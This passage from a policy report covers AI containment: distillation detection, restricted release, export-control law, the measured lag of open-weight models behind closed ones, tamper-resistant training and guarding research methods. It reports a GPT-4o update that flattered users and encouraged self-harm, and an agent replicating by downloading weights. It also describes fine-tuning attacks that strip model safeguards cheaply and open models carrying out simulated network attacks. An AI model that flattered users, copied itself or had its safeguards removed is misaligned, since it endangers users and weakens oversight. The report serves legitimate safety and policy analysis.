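Even a conclusive match would prove only that watermarked text reached the student. The text might have come from the company's own accounts, from a data vendor or from public web pages where honest customers had posted their answers. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts from vendors. The test also doesn't measure how much the student improved. Anthropic's two reports don't mention watermarks and rely on account records, which can show who asked the questions but not what happened to the answers.

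*Fingerprints* identify a model by features it has anyway or by secret behaviour its developer has trained into it. Three kinds support different conclusions:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Two models' weights are closely related | One model was copied or adapted from the other | Distillation into a separate model, which leaves the student with its own weights |
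| A secret prompt produces a planted answer | The model, or text containing that answer, came from the developer | How much else the student learned |
| The model's writing resembles another's | The two may have learned from similar text | Whether one company took the text from the other |

Similar style is the easiest evidence of distillation to find, but also the weakest. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier that identified whether a text came from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek with 97.1% accuracy. But it only had to choose among five known models, which is much easier than deciding whether a sixth had been trained on the output of one of them. A model calling itself Claude is also weak evidence, since the web now contains plenty of text written by Claude.

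A developer could give each suspicious account a different planted answer. If a student model later repeated an answer that only one account had received, the developer could link the model to that account. The answers would have to be harmless, because some of the suspicious accounts would belong to honest users. The method might also fail if the distiller discarded the planted answers, or if the student model saw them too few times to learn them.

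Examiners also need to test the right model. If Moonshot and DeepSeek did forward requests to Claude, examiners testing their online services might have received Claude's answers and mistaken Claude for a model distilled from it. Many of the accused companies publish their models' weights, so examiners can avoid this by downloading the model and running it on a separate computer.

### Restricted release and the law

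A developer can also offer its best model to only a few approved customers, which makes distillation much easier to detect. With 500 customers, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of them raises only five false alarms, and staff can telephone all five customers. Anthropic restricts its Mythos models in this way. It reported in September that it had seen no attempts to distil them, and all the campaigns it described had targeted models on general sale.

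Restricted release can fail, however. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* reports that Anthropic was investigating a claim that somebody had gained unauthorised access to Mythos. Restriction also denies the model to everyone outside the approved group, including people who would use it to defend their systems. Most developers need to sell their best models widely to pay for them, so restriction will usually only delay distillation.

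Legal protection against distillation is limited so far. Distillation is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their outputs to develop competing models. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would require the government to assess model extraction attacks, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. A House committee approved the bill in April, but in mid-November Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it.

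The government already has another option, the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the organisations on it. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and listings would be "on the table". *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that the government had listed no Chinese developer over distillation by mid-October.

Another bill, introduced on 22 October, would have the government's standards institute, NIST, work with companies to define distillation attacks and develop voluntary standards for detecting them. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*, the bill would also cover cloud companies and other suppliers of computing power. Customers and outside researchers can't currently judge the detectors, but they could if the standards included published error rates.

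The strongest measures at the end of 2026 concern computing power. Since 19 November, certain data centres outside the United States have needed a licence to rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Those that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to get one, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). In early December, congressional leaders agreed to add three more bills to the annual defence package, but Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* describes all three as measures on chips and chipmaking equipment.

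Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that defences against distillation take effect sooner than limits on chips, because distilled answers mainly improve a model after its basic training. A shortage of chips, he said, does more to delay the large training runs behind a new flagship model. Chip limits do little to prevent small-scale distillation, because the new rule applies only above the equivalent of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 processors, and Muennighoff and colleagues trained their student model on 16.

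## Open weights and leaked methods

A developer can prevent all weight theft and distillation and still lose its exclusive hold on a capability, because other companies publish the weights of models that are almost as good. Measurements made in 2026 put the best open-weight models roughly four to seven months behind the best closed ones. Training published models to resist misuse has had mixed results at best. Research methods spread too, through conversations, departing staff and independent discovery, and are harder to guard than weights.

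### Publication can't be undone

In April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that people download more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI can't change or delete their copies.

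Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models that people have altered to disable their safeguards. They also report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

An agent that can reach a download site doesn't need to steal weights to replicate, as Palisade's experiments with Qwen models showed. How much that matters depends on how capable the downloadable models are.

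### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. For each day *d* from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model available and looked for the last date *t* on which the best closed model was not clearly better:

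$$\text{lag}(d)=d-\max\{\,t:\Pr(\text{open}_d>\text{best}_t)\ge 0.05\,\}$$

To estimate the probability, Epoch repeatedly drew random samples from its benchmark scores and recalculated the index for each. The rule was generous, since the open model had to beat the older closed one in only 5% of these samples. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, scored 151.6, which was below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier. When Epoch required the open model to score strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

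Even six months may be an underestimate. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and Epoch can't include the leading developers' unreleased models in its comparison, though these are sometimes their most capable.

In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covered only computer security and put the lag at four to seven months. The institute tested models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated company networks where the model must carry out a long attack by itself. The main simulation has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

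| Open model | Test | Closed model used for comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 32-step attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 32-step attack | Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did better | More than 7 months |

The headline range is for Z.AI's GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two open models. UK AISI didn't tune its set-up to get the most out of either model, so it may have slightly underestimated their abilities. It also gives less weight to the simulated attacks, because it had fewer of them and couldn't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or persistence. The simulations also had no active defenders.

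It isn't clear whether the gap is closing. UK AISI's figure has fallen from the 6 to 10 months it measured for open models released between January and September 2025. Epoch's general figure has risen slightly from an average of three months in an earlier study. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer estimate, from 16 October, of 6 to 7 months for computer security.

### How long a barrier keeps a capability scarce

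Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. Even if it had guarded the weights perfectly and nobody had distilled the model, anyone could have downloaded GLM-5.2 in June and got similar results on the short security tasks. Perfect protection would have kept that level of skill scarce for about four months. The longer attacks would have stayed out of reach for longer, because on those, GLM-5.2 had only caught up with Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

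Defenders can use the same dates to plan. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. If the lag of four to seven months held, a comparable open model would arrive between late August and late November, and a hospital or bank would have until then to fix the weaknesses GPT-5.5 could find. UK AISI calls this period *preparation time*, but warns that the lag it measured doesn't predict how soon open models will match GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which were unusually large improvements.

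Moonshot's Kimi K3 offered an early check in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. But K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, which at most a handful of closed models had done before. On a separate set of 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, K3 never gained the ability to run code of its choice, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20.

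These figures affect how much protection is worth buying. A cap on outgoing data might make stealing a model's weights take three years, but open models will probably have matched the model long before then. The protection still preserves the developer's lead, because open models have to catch up again each time the developer builds a new model. But it can't keep any particular capability scarce for much longer than open models take to catch up.

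How far open models lag behind closed ones depends partly on containment. Z.AI, Moonshot and DeepSeek publish some of the best open models, and American agencies accuse all three of distilling closed ones. If the agencies are right, better defences against distillation would lengthen the lag, perhaps considerably. It would also lengthen if these companies stopped publishing their models. Alibaba already offers its large Qwen3-Max model only through an API.

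### Training open weights to resist misuse

*Tamper-resistant training* is meant to make a safeguard survive *fine-tuning*, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Researchers usually measure resistance by how many training steps, or small updates to the weights, the safeguard survives. Someone with enough steps and data can undo any safeguard, so the practical aim is to make removal require a lot of both.

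Safeguards added after the main training have held up badly. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Casper's team, which found that developers often claim their defences can resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. When other researchers tested these defences, the best withstood only several hundred.

Hossain and colleagues then ran their own tests on 21 open models, including five versions of one Llama model that other teams had hardened. They tried nine kinds of tampering, with 40 settings for each, and counted only results in which the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general test. A grader rated the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly the model complied. Every model scored above 0.74 in its worst case. The study concerns refusals, which leave the underlying knowledge in place.

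Strict filtering of the training data does better, as O'Brien's 10,000-step result showed, and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls it the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far. Undoing it may still cost very little. The same study filtered viral proteins out of the training data for protein sequence models, and a single full attempt to restore the missing ability cost about $50 in computing. The cost would be higher for the leading language models, which are much larger.

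In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model on filtered data while repeatedly adjusting its weights to make it worse at predicting medical text. At 1 billion weights, fine-tuning this model to match an unfiltered model on medical papers took over 20 times as many tokens as fine-tuning a model trained on filtered data alone. This is the strongest recent result, but the model was small and medicine stood in for more dangerous subjects. A twentyfold increase would also raise the cost of a $50 attack to only $1,000.

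Another team disputes what such tests measure. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that O'Brien's results come from the *parameterisation*, the particular set of numbers that represents the model. Different sets can give exactly the same answers and yet respond differently to training. A toy model with one weight, *w*, shows how. Write *w* as a constant *c* times another number *u*, and train *u* instead. One step then changes *w* by:

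$$\Delta w=-\eta\,c^2\,L'(w)$$

Here η is the step size and *L′* is the slope of the loss. If *c* is 0.1, each step moves the model only a hundredth as far as when *c* is 1, so the model appears to withstand roughly 100 times as many steps, although its knowledge is unchanged. The researchers report that they could use few resources to give an unfiltered model the same apparent resistance as O'Brien's filtered one. If they are right, step counts are a poor measure of safety, and filtering may add little or no resistance to fine-tuning. A filtered model would still lack knowledge of the material when it is first released.

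Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works for whole scientific fields but not for narrow topics or for tendencies such as rudeness. They cite a test in which one version of it had no useful effect on gpt-oss, and they consider it an open question whether filtering can remove offensive hacking skills without removing defensive ones. Other proposals would encrypt the weights so that the model runs only with authorisation, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that nobody has demonstrated these methods at the scale of the leading models.

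### Why ideas are harder to guard than files

A company can also catch up by learning how a rival trains its models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call such knowledge *algorithmic insights*, which include ways of designing and training a model, improving it afterwards, and running it more cheaply. Stolen weights give the thief one model that is useful immediately, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains later, if they have the chips, data and engineers to use it.

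The RAND team identified 44 ways of obtaining such methods, in nine categories that range from software break-ins to bribery. Thirty-eight also apply to weights. Five of the remaining six involve getting information from people or by watching and listening: questioning staff, learning from former employees, observing from outside a building, observing from inside it, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The sixth is tampering with training data so that a model later leaks what it has learned.

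Capping the rate of outgoing data slows the theft of weights because the files are large, but even at 10 kilobytes per second, a 1,000-word description of a new training method would get out in under a second. Someone could also remember the method and tell others. Participants in RAND's workshop thought that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, on which today's language models rely, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Researchers also need to discuss their methods to do their work, whereas few need to copy the weights.

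RAND's five levels for methods match its five classes of attacker and add to the measures for weights:

| Level | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|
| 1 | Private versions of AI tools for internal tests; software that watches important computers for intrusions |
| 2 | Sensitive research shared only with teams that need it; formal exit procedures for departing staff |
| 3 | Research divided into formal compartments; no personal devices for AI research; screening of new staff |
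| 4 | Networks with no outside connection; false information planted to trace leaks; staff must report relationships |
| 5 | No remote work on protected methods; living quarters on site; nobody works in two of the most sensitive compartments |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues based these levels on a literature review and the judgment of 20 experts, not on attempted thefts. The experts broadly agreed about the first two levels. Most of those with a background in intelligence thought soundproofing and shielded rooms were essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money. Nearly everyone accepted that the highest levels would be costly. Dividing research into compartments is a particular problem because it prevents people from combining lines of work, which is often how new ideas in AI arise.

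Baseline precautions seem worthwhile, because the experts thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, careless settings and former employees. AI assistants are a newer risk. An assistant that can read all of a company's code may show an employee work from a compartment they aren't allowed to access.

### When someone else has the same idea

A secret also loses its value when another team discovers it. RAND's report calls the time that a method remains an advantage its *shelf life*, which can be weeks or years. The general rate of progress gives a rough estimate. If better methods go on halving computing needs every eight months, a secret that cuts them by a factor of *k* is worth about:

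$$8\log_2 k\ \text{months}$$

If rivals improve at the average rate, a method that halves the cost gives its owner a lead of eight months, and one that cuts the cost to a tenth gives a lead of a little over two years.

*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* dates the first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview, to September 2024, and the first really capable open one, DeepSeek-R1, to four months later. An open model had taken more than a year to match GPT-4. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces but couldn't hide that the approach worked, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use reasoning models as an example of an idea that outsiders can easily notice and reproduce. R1 isn't a clear case of rediscovery, because American agencies say DeepSeek also distilled OpenAI's models. DeepSeek then published its method, so other developers no longer had to rediscover it.

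### The argument over openness

Published weights let outsiders check a model without asking its developer. UK AISI says some of its safety research needs them, and Merullo's and Venhoff's experiments on models' internals would have been impossible with only an API. Openness also spreads power. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patient data to anyone, and no company can withdraw or change the hospital's copy. Competition from open models also lowers prices. On security tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12.

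Openness can also help defenders, as it did when Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 against OpenAI's agents. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

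A result from October supports Papadatos's point about speed. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes from six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. Defenders can run the same model, but they still have to wait for users to update.

The main argument for restriction is that it can be reversed. A developer can publish a closed model later, but it can't take back a dangerous model it has already published. Restriction works only if other developers do the same, though. Withholding weights adds little safety if a rival publishes an equally capable model the same month, and the company's customers still lose the benefits of openness.

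The risk of a release therefore depends largely on what it adds to what people can already download. The first open model with a given hacking skill might help attackers a lot, but the tenth probably makes little difference. Papadatos objects only to releasing models with dangerous capabilities, and the companies that defended open weights in July conceded that the risks were real. The two sides could in principle agree on most releases and argue only about the few that are more capable than any earlier open model.

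For those few, a developer could sell access first and publish the weights later, so that testers and defenders have time to act. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3, but the planned gap was only 11 days, from 16 to 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July and found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. TechInformed reports that Moonshot has since released the weights. The gap was long enough for testers to measure the danger, but hospitals and banks would need months to prepare for it.
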